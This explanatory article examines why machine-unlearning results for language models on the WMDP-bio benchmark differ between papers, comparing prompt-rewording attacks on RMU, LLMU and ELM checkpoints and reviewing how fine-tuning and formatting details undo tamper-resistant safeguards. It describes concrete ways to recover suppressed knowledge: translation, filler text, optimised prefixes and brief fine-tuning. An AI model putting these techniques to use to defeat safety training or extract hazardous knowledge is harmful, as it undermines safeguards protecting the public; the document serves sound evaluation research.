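# Reproducing machine unlearning results for language models: why numbers differ between papers and how to report it

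## What unlearning studies measure and what counts as reproducing them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. A company that has trained a model on that data would rather edit the model than train a new one. With large language models, researchers have also turned to broader targets, such as copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

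Papers disagree about whether unlearning methods work, even when they test the same model. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, concluded that two well-known methods mostly teach a model to refuse, leaving the knowledge in place. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, asked one of the same unlearned models similar questions and judged its unlearning robust.

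### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms. The forget set is the data whose content the model should lose, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose content it should keep. Unlearning turns a base model into an unlearned model, which would ideally be compared with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

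Few researchers can afford that yardstick for a large language model or have the model's full training data, so they use substitutes for both sets. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used biomedical papers from PubMed as the forget set for biology and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared a retain set of ordinary biology texts, but found that unlearning worked better when the two sets had little in common.

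Researchers also disagree about what the unlearned model should be like. Feng and colleagues describe exact unlearning, which aims for a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set. They also describe approximate unlearning, which aims to remove the data's influence in a statistical sense. Under the looser heuristic approach, a model only has to refuse to produce the unwanted content. Doshi and Stickland require the model to lose access to the information without much harm to its general abilities, and nobody should be able to recover the information by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) or reading its internal states. A model that holds the knowledge but declines every question about it passes the heuristic test and fails theirs, so two papers can report the same numbers and reach different conclusions about whether the unlearning worked.

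The discussion below refers to three unlearning methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, scrambles the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, when it processes text like that in the forget set. LLMU trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write as if it lacked the knowledge.

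### WMDP-bio and the 25% line

The usual test for unlearning methods is the WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A harmless example in the same format is "Which part of a cell produces most of its usable energy?", with the options nucleus, ribosome, mitochondrion and Golgi apparatus.

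To avoid publishing a list of dangerous facts, Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about knowledge that precedes, neighbours or forms part of the dangerous kind. They also removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to release and used them to check the proxy. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. This supports the proxy, but the check covered only two models and one unlearning method. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

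WMDP-bio, the biology part, has 1,273 questions, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, but an earlier breakdown by Li and colleagues lists 1,520. According to a copy of the project's notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the benchmark's maintainers removed some biology questions on 23 April 2024 because the questions had too little potential for misuse. They asked users to download the files again. Anyone reproducing an early result should check the number of questions, because scores from an older copy are based on a different set.

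With four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right on average, or about 318 of the 1,273 questions. If the guesses are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273, or about 1.2 percentage points, so about 95% of such models would score between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score of 30% is therefore low but still above chance. By comparison, Doshi and Stickland measured 66.3% for the original Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model that many unlearning studies use as their base.

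A model with ruined weights would also score about 25%, so that score alone doesn't show unlearning. Papers therefore also test what the model has kept, most often with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU, with the WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

### Why the same question comes in several wordings

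If an unlearned model fails the question about the cell, it may have lost the fact, or it may have learned to produce nonsense whenever a prompt contains a word like "mitochondrion". Rewording the question can sometimes distinguish the two cases. If the model answers correctly when the question avoids technical terms or is asked in Turkish, it still has the fact, and the training only stopped it from answering the original wording.

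This reasoning motivated the tests in Doshi and Stickland, who suspected that unlearning adds a filter that reacts to a question's surface form. They replaced jargon with common words, turned questions into poems and conversations, and translated them. They also placed five solved questions on another subject before the real one, to make the model more likely to answer. Jang and colleagues used most of the same kinds of changes.

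An earlier case shows why one test is not enough. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich trained a version of the chat model Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They judged success by "Familiarity", a score that GPT-4 gave to the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages, and the score fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then asked the model trivia questions about the books. It did about as well as the original model, and slightly better on short-answer questions. They argued that the training had taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary, which lowers the Familiarity score.

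Lynch and colleagues also translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. But the original model was itself much worse in those languages, so they drew only a weak conclusion. The same caution applies to any translated benchmark. A low score in Bengali, for example, is weak evidence of unlearning without the base model's score on the same Bengali questions.

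Feng and colleagues argue that some tests make the opposite error, counting knowledge that the test itself supplied as knowledge the model had kept. They studied prefixes of about 100 tokens, optimised by a search algorithm to draw out answers. They calculated that such a prefix can carry roughly 1,500 bits, about enough to specify the correct letter for more than half of the questions in WMDP-bio. In one experiment, they optimised a prefix on a model they had overtrained on the test questions. The same prefix raised the score of an ordinary model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The objection applies much less to poems and translations, which are not optimised against the answer key. Still, a recovered answer is evidence of retained knowledge only if the new wording did not supply it.

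### Four ways to count the same answers

An unlearned model often gives no usable answer to a multiple-choice question. It may refuse, explain something, or print gibberish instead of a letter. Jang and colleagues count an answer as properly formatted only if the model's next token is exactly A, B, C or D. How a paper treats all other outputs can change its headline figure more than the unlearning does.

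Take 100 harmless questions about cells. The model answers 40 of them with an allowed letter, and 16 of those answers are correct.

Coverage is the share of questions that get an allowed letter, here 40%. Accuracy when answered is the share correct among those, 16 out of 40, which also happens to be 40%. Raw accuracy is the share correct among all questions, with unreadable answers counted as wrong: 16 out of 100, or 16%. These three measures obey an identity:

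raw accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answered

In the example, 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

Before producing a token, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To measure logit accuracy, the evaluator takes whichever of the four answer letters has the highest logit as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. Every question therefore gets an answer. Suppose the highest-scoring letter is right on 15 of the 60 questions the model left unanswered, as expected from guessing. Logit accuracy is then 16 + 15 out of 100, or 31%.

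So one model, on one set of questions, has an accuracy of 16%, 40% or 31%. None of these figures is a mistake. Trouble starts when a reader compares a 16% from one paper with a 31% from another, or when a new wording changes how often the model answers. Imagine that a rephrased version of the questions gets the model to answer 80 of them, and that the 40 additional answers are pure guesses, 10 of them right:

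| Measure | Original wording | Rephrased wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40 of 100 = 40% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Accuracy when answered | 16 of 40 = 40% | 26 of 80 = 32.5% |
| Raw accuracy | 16 of 100 = 16% | 26 of 100 = 26% |
| Logit accuracy | 31 of 100 = 31% | 31 of 100 = 31% |

Raw accuracy has risen by more than half, although the model has shown no new knowledge. Accuracy when answered has fallen, but this does not indicate lost knowledge, because the 40 questions the model answered at first were not a random sample and may have been the ones it found easiest. Logit accuracy is unchanged in this example, but a user who reads only the model's text never sees the logits, so when all four letters have very low scores, which one scores highest may have no practical meaning.

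A raw accuracy far below 25% is especially suspect, because guessing does not produce a score like 16% on a test as long as WMDP-bio. Either many answers are missing or the model systematically avoids the correct options, and checking coverage will usually show which.

The identity also gives a quick check on a published table. For RMU on the original WMDP-bio questions, Jang and colleagues report a coverage of 36.92%, an accuracy when answered of 38.72% and a raw accuracy of 14.30%. These figures match 470 answered questions out of 1,273, with 182 correct, so the three columns are consistent and come from the current version of the test. If coverage times accuracy when answered does not equal raw accuracy, at least one column follows a different rule or contains an error.

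### Three tasks that share the name "reproduction"

Researchers can reproduce an unlearning result in three ways. They can rerun the original code on the original data, repeat the study from its written description with their own code and rephrased questions, or test the same claim on new materials, such as another model, benchmark or way of asking.

The official terms fit these only roughly. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data. Repeating a study from its description falls somewhere between the two. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer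 science, distinguishes the terms by who made the materials. Another team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the original authors' materials, and replicates it by obtaining it with materials of its own. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, so the word in a paper's abstract doesn't reliably show what its authors did. Jang and colleagues, for instance, call part of their method a "replication" of prior work. It is safer to list what stayed the same and what changed.

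A failed rerun is the easiest to interpret. If the same checkpoint (one saved set of model weights), questions and code give a clearly different number, the published materials do not produce the published result. The cause may be trivial, such as a software update or a replaced question file. A rerun does not settle whether the unlearned model still holds the knowledge, even if it succeeds, because it repeats any scoring bug in the original code. A rerun that repeats the unlearning itself can also miss the original number without anyone having made an error. Doshi and Stickland report that training with RMU and LLMU is highly random, with performance varying significantly between checkpoints even under identical settings.

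When a team repeats a study from its description and fails to get the same result, there are several possible explanations. The description may omit a step that matters, the second team may have misread it, or the first result may have been a fluke or a mistake. The failure alone shows only that the description, as that team followed it, was not enough to obtain the result. This is useful to know, but it does not yet show that the first study was wrong.

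Repeating a study with new materials tests how far its claim extends. If rephrasing recovers knowledge from one unlearned model and not from another, both measurements can be correct, but the claim applies more narrowly. In the Harry Potter case, Lynch and colleagues did not dispute the 77% drop in Familiarity, and their own tests of the same model confirmed that the drop generalised to other prompts. The results on trivia questions contradicted only the broader interpretation that the model no longer knew the books.

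## One failed reproduction: prompt tests of RMU on WMDP-bio

Jang and colleagues tried to repeat a study by Doshi and Stickland from its written description, and got results that disagreed with it. Both teams tested the same checkpoint, a copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and put online. Jang and colleagues had to write their own rephrased questions, because the public code for the original study did not include them. From here on, the reference paper is Doshi and Stickland's, and the reproducing paper is Jang and colleagues'.

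### Where the tenfold increase came from

Doshi and Stickland studied LLMU and RMU on two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested three tasks: unlearning the biology part of WMDP, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and biology articles from Wikipedia. Their appendices list 17 subjects for the five solved examples in five-shot prompts and 25 kinds of rewording, including translations into 11 languages. For each model and task, they published the score on the unmodified questions and the best score from any of these tests.

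According to the paper's abstract, five-shot prompting or simple rephrasing can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The only two increases that large come from Llama unlearned with LLMU. Its raw accuracy rose from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP-bio when the questions were in Hindi, and from 1.0% to 17.8% on the cybersecurity questions when they were in Farsi. Such ratios depend heavily on the starting accuracy. The published figures imply that the model gave a readable answer to only about one in twenty of the original WMDP-bio questions, so almost any change that made it answer more often would have multiplied its score.

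The increases for RMU were much smaller. The largest was on the Wikipedia task, where translation into Telugu tripled Zephyr's score from 9.7% to 29.8%. On WMDP-bio, the largest increase for the public Zephyr checkpoint came from translation into Hindi, which doubled raw accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. A team testing this checkpoint on WMDP-bio would be trying to reproduce that doubling, so finding no tenfold increase would not contradict the reference paper.

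Choosing the best of 42 tests inflates the published score a little. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. If all 42 tests had worked equally well, picking the highest would have added perhaps two or three points, far less than the 14.7 points that Doshi and Stickland found. Only the highest-scoring test has a published score, which is a bigger problem for anyone repeating the study because the two papers can be compared directly for this checkpoint only on the Hindi rewording.

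### The two sets of numbers

Jang and colleagues applied their own versions of the rewordings to eight unlearning methods and three families of models. The figures for the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint on WMDP-bio are:

| Measure | Reference paper | Reproducing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified questions: raw accuracy | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Unmodified questions: accuracy when answered | 39.1% | 38.7% |
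| Unmodified questions: coverage | about 37% (calculated) | 36.9% |
| Hindi translation: raw accuracy | 29.3% | 15.9% and 17.6% |
| Hindi translation: accuracy when answered | 32.1% | 31.4% and 34.1% |
| Hindi translation: coverage | about 91% (calculated) | 50.6% and 51.6% |

The reference paper has no column for coverage, but readers can calculate it by dividing raw accuracy by accuracy when answered. The reproducing paper has two rows for Hindi with the same label and doesn't explain how they differ.

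On the unmodified questions, the two raw accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,273 questions. This suggests that both teams used the same weights and counted unreadable answers the same way. On the Hindi questions, the gap is between 11.7 and 13.4 points, which is too large for sampling error, and nearly all of it comes from differences in coverage.

None of the other rewordings raised RMU's accuracy much in the reproducing paper either. Of these, Latin filler text in front of the question raised raw accuracy the most, to 19.3%. Raw accuracy was lower than on the original wording in 12 of the 19 rows for modified questions, with a minimum of 9.4% for questions rewritten as conversations. Logit accuracy stayed between 27.4% and 33.4%, compared with 30.2% for the original wording.

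On this evidence, Jang and colleagues called RMU robust. They also checked the questions where the RMU model did not output an allowed letter. If the model could still identify the correct answers but failed to state them, the correct letter should often have had the highest logit of the four. It did for 25.2% of these questions, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence against the idea that RMU leaves the knowledge intact and only makes the model refuse to answer.

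Jang and colleagues' interpretation is less settled than the word "robust" suggests. When the model did answer, it was right almost 39% of the time, well above chance, and they write that this supports Doshi and Stickland's hypothesis of suppressed knowledge. But they later conclude from the logits that the model is not suppressing knowledge through its output format. The model clearly kept some knowledge on the questions it answered, but the prompts they tried did not bring out more of it.

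### What the project notes record

Jang and colleagues did this work between February and May 2025 in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, where mentees do a part-time research project under a mentor. The team's public project notes include a history of the reproduction that the paper omits. The notes are informal, and many entries look like automatic summaries of meeting transcripts, including one that incorrectly gives the reference paper's title as "Does Learning Trillion".

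The notes need checking against the published tables. Two entries from March list 30–40% as the share of questions the RMU model left unanswered, but in the published table 37% is the share it answered. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from roughly 66% before unlearning to 39% in both papers, but another entry records it as about the same.

By 5 March the team had the reference paper's code running, but the rephrased WMDP questions were missing from it, so the team asked the reference authors for them. By 12 March it had matched the published score on the unmodified questions. With five-shot prompting, in which the model sees five solved examples first, the model answered more questions but its performance fell slightly. In April the team recorded a drop from about 31% to 25% with solved examples, but those examples seem to have come from WMDP. Doshi and Stickland had used examples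 from unrelated MMLU subjects, so the April result does not test their claim.

According to the entry for 19 March, the team generated its rephrased questions with Anthropic's Claude Haiku instead of Claude Opus to save money. The published paper names Haiku 3.5 as the model that wrote the rephrasings and translations, and describes the choice as "following the convention" of the reference paper, so a reader who has only the paper would assume that both teams had used the same model. By 30 April the team had spent only a small part of its $500 budget, but it listed tests with other translation models among the ideas not worth pursuing for now.

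By 12 May the team was drafting its paper and knew that its results differed from the reference paper's. It listed differences in model implementation, prompts and degree of unlearning as possible reasons, and planned to discuss the discrepancy, probably in an appendix. The main text of the published paper does not mention a failed reproduction.

The most detailed entry is for 14 May, the last weekly meeting. The team had found 6% where the reference paper had 25%. It suspected that the gap came from the different translation models (Haiku and Opus) and from changes to the method that the reference authors had not reported. According to the notes, which are a second-hand source, the reference authors had replied that they no longer had access to their rephrased question sets. The team decided to use its own results as the baseline.

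One follow-up task from that meeting was to rerun the Bengali translations with Opus, but the notes contain no outcome. The published table for RMU has two Bengali rows, with raw accuracies of 14.1% and 13.4%. One of them could be the rerun, but the table doesn't confirm it. According to a final checklist, the rephrased questions are not part of the released materials, although the instructions that produced them are in the paper. Outside researchers therefore cannot download the two Hindi translations to compare them.

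### The unexplained 6% and 25%

Both figures appear in the notes as "coverage", without the name of the model or the type of rewording. The figures do not match the results for the public RMU checkpoint. Its lowest coverage in the reproducing paper's table is 22.7%, for questions rewritten as conversations, and its coverage in Bengali is above 42%.

The best match may be a different model, Zephyr unlearned with LLMU. Doshi and Stickland report a raw accuracy of 25.4% for it, and their best test for that model was translation into Bengali. This is an inference, but several details in the SPAR notes support it. The team specifically planned to rerun Bengali, aimed to run an LLMU model the same week, and had asked Doshi and Stickland for their LLMU checkpoints in April. A difference in the degree of unlearning would be a plausible explanation if the team had tested another LLMU checkpoint, but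 it makes little sense for RMU, where both teams used the same weights. If the inference is right, the notes mislabel the 25%, because the coverage for LLMU in Bengali works out to about 76%.

Another candidate is the Zephyr model that Doshi and Stickland unlearned with RMU on Wikipedia articles. The reference paper's figures imply a coverage of 25% for that model, and the entry for 14 May also mentions a request for RMU weights. This reading fits the word "coverage" better, but it gives no reason to suspect the translations. Until somebody finds the original run, the 6% and 25% should not be cited as the size of the gap for RMU on WMDP-bio, and the Hindi figures in the table above should be used instead.

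### Where the evidence agrees

The two papers agree on the RMU checkpoint's low coverage of the original questions and on its accuracy when it does answer.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a third team (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured a logit accuracy of 29.9% for the same public checkpoint on WMDP-bio, almost the same as the 30.2% in the reproducing paper.

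Doshi and Stickland found that a little further training undoes RMU, and so did Łucki and colleagues. Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. The Zephyr RMU checkpoint then scored 65.7% on WMDP-bio, compared with 66.3% for the original Zephyr. Łucki and colleagues trained on only ten samples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the material RMU targeted. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% they measured for the original model, and general ability on MMLU fell by less than two points.

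That increase amounts to about 400 more correct answers. The model could hardly have learned that much from ten texts on other subjects, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is the strongest evidence here that RMU did not remove the knowledge, and it does not depend on translations.

Jang and colleagues assumed an adversary who sees the model's outputs and logits but cannot change its weights. They did not test fine-tuning, so "robust" in their paper means robust against the prompts they tried. The checkpoint can meet that standard and still fail Doshi and Stickland's, which also requires that fine-tuning not recover the unlearned knowledge.

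The robustness seems to have limits even against prompts alone. Łucki and colleagues used a search algorithm to construct a prefix that raised the checkpoint's score from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the weights. Feng and colleagues' objection that an optimised prefix can itself supply answers could apply here, but the search used only six benchmark questions, so the prefix is unlikely to contain the answers to the other 1,267.

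### A new result for ELM

Jang and colleagues also found a large recovery with ELM, which Doshi and Stickland did not test. When Jang and colleagues put a passage of meaningless Hindi filler text before each question, Zephyr unlearned with ELM reached a raw accuracy of 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%. With the same filler, the RMU checkpoint scored 15.4%.

The table's raw accuracy of 18.3% for ELM on the unmodified questions does not match the coverage and accuracy when answered in the same row, which multiply to 28.6%. Those two columns and the logit columns beside them also have the same values as in the Vietnamese row, which suggests a copying error. A separate logit-based run gives 30.2% for the unmodified questions and 55.1% with Hindi filler, so it is safer to report an increase from about 30% to somewhat over 55% than one from 18.3%.

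Better formatting cannot explain an increase of that size, because logit accuracy also rose by about 25 points. The filler contains nothing about biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. The filler also raised logit accuracy in three other models unlearned with ELM, from 28.9% to 47.2% for Mistral-7B, from 33.0% to 53.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 34.5% to 59.2% for Llama-3-8B.

Nobody has explained why it works. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens may disrupt the suppression it learned. An August 2025 to-do list in the SPAR notes, based on reviewers' comments, includes finding evidence for this or softening the claim. Translating the questions into Hindi left the Zephyr ELM model at 28.3%, so Hindi alone is not enough. English and Latin filler both raised the model's raw accuracy to about 39%, so part of the effect may come from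 putting any irrelevant text before the question.

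## Establishing exactly what the reference paper did

A team that works from a paper's written description has to know which version it is following. Doshi and Stickland posted version 2 of their paper in November 2024 and version 3 in February 2025. For the RMU checkpoint that Jang and colleagues tested, the two versions report different tests as the most effective and give different scores.

### A reporting rule that disappeared

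In version 2, Doshi and Stickland ignored any test in which accuracy when answered fell below 35%, because they considered such answers too close to guessing to be useful. If every test fell below 35%, they recorded the best score as 0 and called the unlearning successful. In version 3, they dropped the rule and cited a Z-test, a standard check of whether a proportion differs from a reference value by more than chance would explain.

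The best tests on WMDP-bio changed as follows, with accuracy when answered in brackets where it is known:

| Unlearned model | Version 2: best test and raw accuracy | Version 3: best test and raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr RMU | Five solved law questions, 27.4% (35.0%) | Hindi translation, 29.3% (32.1%) |
| Zephyr LLMU | Technical terms removed, 22.0% (60.5%) | Bengali translation, 25.4% (about 33%, calculated) |
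| Llama LLMU | Hindi translation, 37.4% (48.6%) | Hindi translation, 37.4% |
| Llama RMU | 0 (below 35% in every test) | 21.3% |

Dropping the rule is enough to explain both Zephyr rows. Accuracy when answered is below 35% on the Hindi and Bengali tests, so version 2's rule would have excluded them. Zephyr RMU scores 14.6% on the unmodified questions in both versions, so Doshi and Stickland probably reported the same runs under a new rule.

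The old rule kept a test from ranking above others merely because it made the model guess more often. With technical terms removed, Zephyr LLMU answered about 36% of the questions and got 60.5% of those right, for a raw accuracy of 22.0%. A test that made the same model answer every question at random would score 25%, and so would rank higher on raw accuracy.

But the 35% cut-off was strict. Zephyr RMU answered about 1,160 questions in the Hindi test. Pure guessing on that many has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so 32.1% is more than five standard errors above chance. Version 2 therefore left out a result that guessing cannot plausibly explain. The law test that replaced it had an accuracy when answered of exactly 35.0%, so a 36% cut-off would have excluded it too.

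The Llama RMU row changed the most. Its 0 in version 2 is a placeholder, since the model scores 10.8% on the unmodified questions in the same row. The unmodified questions also failed the rule, with 29.6% accuracy when the model answered. Version 2 lists as a limitation that Doshi and Stickland were unable to recover meaningful performance from Llama RMU on WMDP, a statement that version 3 drops. Someone who read the paper in November would conclude that this model resisted every attempt to recover performance, while someone who read it in February would see its raw accuracy double. The placeholder may also have distorted the plots in version 2, which measure how much each model has unlearned by its best test score. If the 0 was plotted unchanged, Llama RMU would appear to have unlearned everything.

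When results change between versions, the explanation may be in the comment field of the preprint listing, the commit history of the code, or the new version's appendices. If none of these explains the change, readers may still be able to infer a reason from the tables, as above, but only the authors can confirm it.

The new rule cannot explain why the two teams got different results in Hindi, because it affects which score Doshi and Stickland published but not how often the model answered.

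### One published score out of 42

Doshi and Stickland used 42 tests but published only the best score for each model and task. Twenty-five of the tests are rewordings: 11 translations, three kinds of filler text, six combinations of filler with a conversation or a poem, and five other rewrites.

Without the other 41 scores, nobody can tell whether Hindi was exceptional. If most tests brought Zephyr RMU to 27% or 28%, almost any change to the prompt would get past the unlearning. If only Hindi reached 29.3% and the rest stayed near 15%, the effect would be specific to Hindi, or to one particular translation. The published table is consistent with both, though they imply different things about how RMU works. The table also omits tests that lowered the score.

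Jang and colleagues printed a row for every rewording they ran on this checkpoint, so a later team can check any of them. Their main table covers 17 of the 25 rewordings in the reference paper. It leaves out the six combinations, the version that also simplifies the answer options, and Telugu, which appears only in a separate table of logit accuracy.

### Two designs called "five-shot"

Version 2 gives a second published score for Zephyr RMU on WMDP-bio, 27.4% with five solved law questions in the prompt. Five-shot prompting was the best test in that version for six of the ten scored combinations of model and task, including all four models that had unlearned Wikipedia's biology articles.

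Five-shot prompting did not help Jang and colleagues retrieve knowledge. According to their appendix, their solved examples were other WMDP-bio questions, whereas Doshi and Stickland used unrelated MMLU questions. Both groups call their design "5-shot", so someone who read only the main text of each paper would think the results contradict each other.

There is reason to expect the two designs to affect RMU differently, because five additional WMDP-bio questions show the model more of the text that triggers the scrambling, while five law questions show the answer format without that text. The figures in version 2 imply that the law examples raised coverage from about 37% to 78%, while accuracy on answered questions fell from 39.1% to 35.0%. This explanation is only plausible, because nobody has published a direct comparison of the two designs on this checkpoint.

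The law test would also be a good place to restart the reproduction. The checkpoint, WMDP-bio and the MMLU questions are all public, and the test needs no translations or rephrasings. A team would only need to check the code for which five law questions Doshi and Stickland used, and in what order. A result close to 27.4% would confirm that an ordinary prompt can make this checkpoint answer far more often, and the translated questions would become the suspected cause of the mismatch.

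### Contradictions and small print

Version 2 has two contradictions that could send a careful reader in the wrong direction. The first concerns how Doshi and Stickland trained their LLMU models. In its original form, LLMU minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = ε₁ × forget loss + ε₂ × random-answer loss + ε₃ × retain loss

The forget loss makes the unwanted text less likely, the random-answer loss trains the model to give unrelated answers, and the retain loss keeps the model close to the original on other text. In the methods section, Doshi and Stickland write that they used the forget and retain losses and left out the random-answer loss because it suits question-and-answer data better. In the limitations section, however, they write that they did not use the forget loss, because their data was not in question-and-answer format.

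The methods section is almost certainly right. If they had left out both losses, they would have trained on the retain loss alone, which would change very little. Yet Llama's raw accuracy on WMDP-bio fell from 71.0% to 3.0%. They also report tuning ε₁, the weight of the forget loss, and the reason they give in the limitations section fits the random-answer loss. The discrepancy is probably due to a wrong symbol, which checking the training script could confirm.

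The second contradiction is easier to resolve. The paragraph on data lists biology and chemistry as the parts of WMDP to unlearn, but the training description, the metrics and the results table all refer to biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who built a training set from the data paragraph alone would unlearn chemistry instead of cybersecurity. The appendix has a smaller mismatch. Its sample five-shot prompt uses management questions, although management is not among the 17 listed subjects. The prompt may be only an illustration, or the list may be incomplete.

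A paper may mention a departure from standard practice in only a clause. The usual WMDP prompt opens with a line telling the model that the questions are about biology. Doshi and Stickland removed the subject from that line because it made models more likely to refuse. A team using standard evaluation software would restore it without noticing, and might then measure lower coverage. This change probably did not cause the disagreement over Zephyr RMU, since the two teams' scores on the unmodified questions are almost the same.

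Other details are only in the code, including the exact instructions for rephrasing the questions, and the paper does not name the model used to rephrase them. The repository is therefore part of the method, and its commit identifier (which marks one saved state of the code) belongs in the record next to the version of the paper.

The reproducing paper's wording also matters. Jang and colleagues describe their prompting techniques as "inspired by" the reference paper. This is a much weaker claim than "replication" and a reason to compare the two methods step by step.

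### How far small details move a result

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) measured how much such details matter by re-examining two published safeguards, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which are meant to keep working after someone fine-tunes the model. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. TAR does something similar with biology texts, then trains the model further to resist fine-tuning. Its creators tested it on WMDP-bio, where the protected model scored about 25%.

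Qi and colleagues used the published checkpoints. They first repeated the original fine-tuning tests with the original code, then changed one detail after another. For TAR, the figures below are accuracies on WMDP-bio:

| Detail | Safeguard | Original setting | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the fine-tuning data, five random seeds | TAR | No recovery in two set-ups, about 45% in a third | Best run above 60% in all three |
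| Order of the fine-tuning data, five random seeds | RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | Worst run about as harmful as the unprotected model, at two of three learning rates |
| How the learning rate rises and falls | TAR | Results vary widely and some runs fail | Accuracy largely recovers in every run |
| Start-of-text marker before the question | TAR, first checkpoint | 24.0% | 39.8% |
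| Chat formatting, with GPT-4o or people reading the answers | TAR, first checkpoint | About 25% | Above 45% |

The original numbers were reproducible. For both safeguards, they fell within the range of the new runs, and the RepNoise code reproduced the published results when the data order was fixed. But one run in a fixed order could not show how much the outcome depended on that order, so a team can match a published number exactly and still reach a different conclusion after four more runs.

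Many evaluation programs automatically add a start-of-text token. This token changed the protected model's score by almost 16 points, but the unprotected Llama-3's only from 71.1% to 73.2%. Many teams check their set-up by confirming the base model's published score, which would have missed the problem here. It is safer to check the unlearned checkpoint on the unmodified questions, as Jang and colleagues did.

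General ability scores can be just as sensitive. On TAR's second checkpoint, the marker changed the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 24.9% to 0.2%, and the score on a programming test from 21.1% to zero. Both of the unprotected model's scores changed by less than two points.

TAR's creators released that second checkpoint after finding biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. On the new checkpoint, neither the marker nor chat formatting raised the WMDP-bio score, which stayed between 24.3% and 28.1%. Two teams could therefore test "TAR", disagree about whether prompt formatting recovers knowledge, and each be right about the checkpoint they used. Jang and colleagues also tested TAR and called it robust, but their model list gives no version number for it.

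Qi and colleagues read the code and found several details missing from the original papers. TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but a library function could restore a fixed order and override the chosen seed. In the RepNoise code, the fine-tuning loss included the questions and the padding (filler tokens that make all examples equally long). In RepNoise's test set, 75.3% of the items also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. This overlap turned out not to matter much. RepNoise still gave no clear protection when Qi and colleagues used fully separate sets in their own code. A flaw in the code is a reason to run a check, but it may not be the cause of the discrepancy.

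Their study leaves a similar question unresolved. When they also replaced each original training program with a widely used one, fine-tuning undid the safeguards more consistently. For RepNoise, they write in the main text that the two sets of runs differed only in the training program. But according to their appendix, the new runs also calculated the loss on the answers only, and sampled the model's outputs at random, whereas the original code always took the most likely token. Because at least three things changed, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

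These effects are probably larger than usual. Qi and colleagues were looking for settings in which the safeguards fail, and they studied only two methods. Their results show how much a detail can matter, but a reproducing team shouldn't assume that every unreported detail changes the outcome by 15 points.

They also criticise how TAR's creators summarised their tests. The main table gives the average over 28 fine-tuning attacks, 20 of which are variants of one approach on one dataset. Two attacks used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These largely broke the safeguard, but the average doesn't show it. Doshi and Stickland report only the best test, which avoids this problem and makes sense if the concern is an attacker who needs only one prompt that works. However, this leaves out the other results, and a full table would show both.

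### Facts to extract before the first run

The record for each item below should give the answer and its source: the paper, the code, the authors, or an inference. If the numbers later disagree, the items left blank are the first possible causes to check.

- The version and date of the paper, and any change in results, rules or stated limitations between versions.
- The commit of the code, and whether the repository contains every data file that the code needs.
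- The exact checkpoint, with its version or upload date. If the team has to train its own, it also needs the losses, their weights and the training texts.
- The number of questions in the benchmark file.
- The complete prompt for an unmodified question, including any subject line, chat formatting and start-of-text marker.
- For few-shot prompts, the number of solved examples, the dataset they come from, which ones they are and their order.
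- What counts as an answer, and how the scoring treats everything else.
- Any rule that excludes tests, and whether a 0 or a blank in a table marks an excluded result.
- The number of tests the authors ran, the number with a published score, and whether the headline figure is a maximum, an average or a single run.
- For each rewording, the instruction, the generator model and its settings, and whether the answer options changed along with the question.
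- Every source of randomness, such as data order, seeds and sampling, and the number of runs behind each figure.

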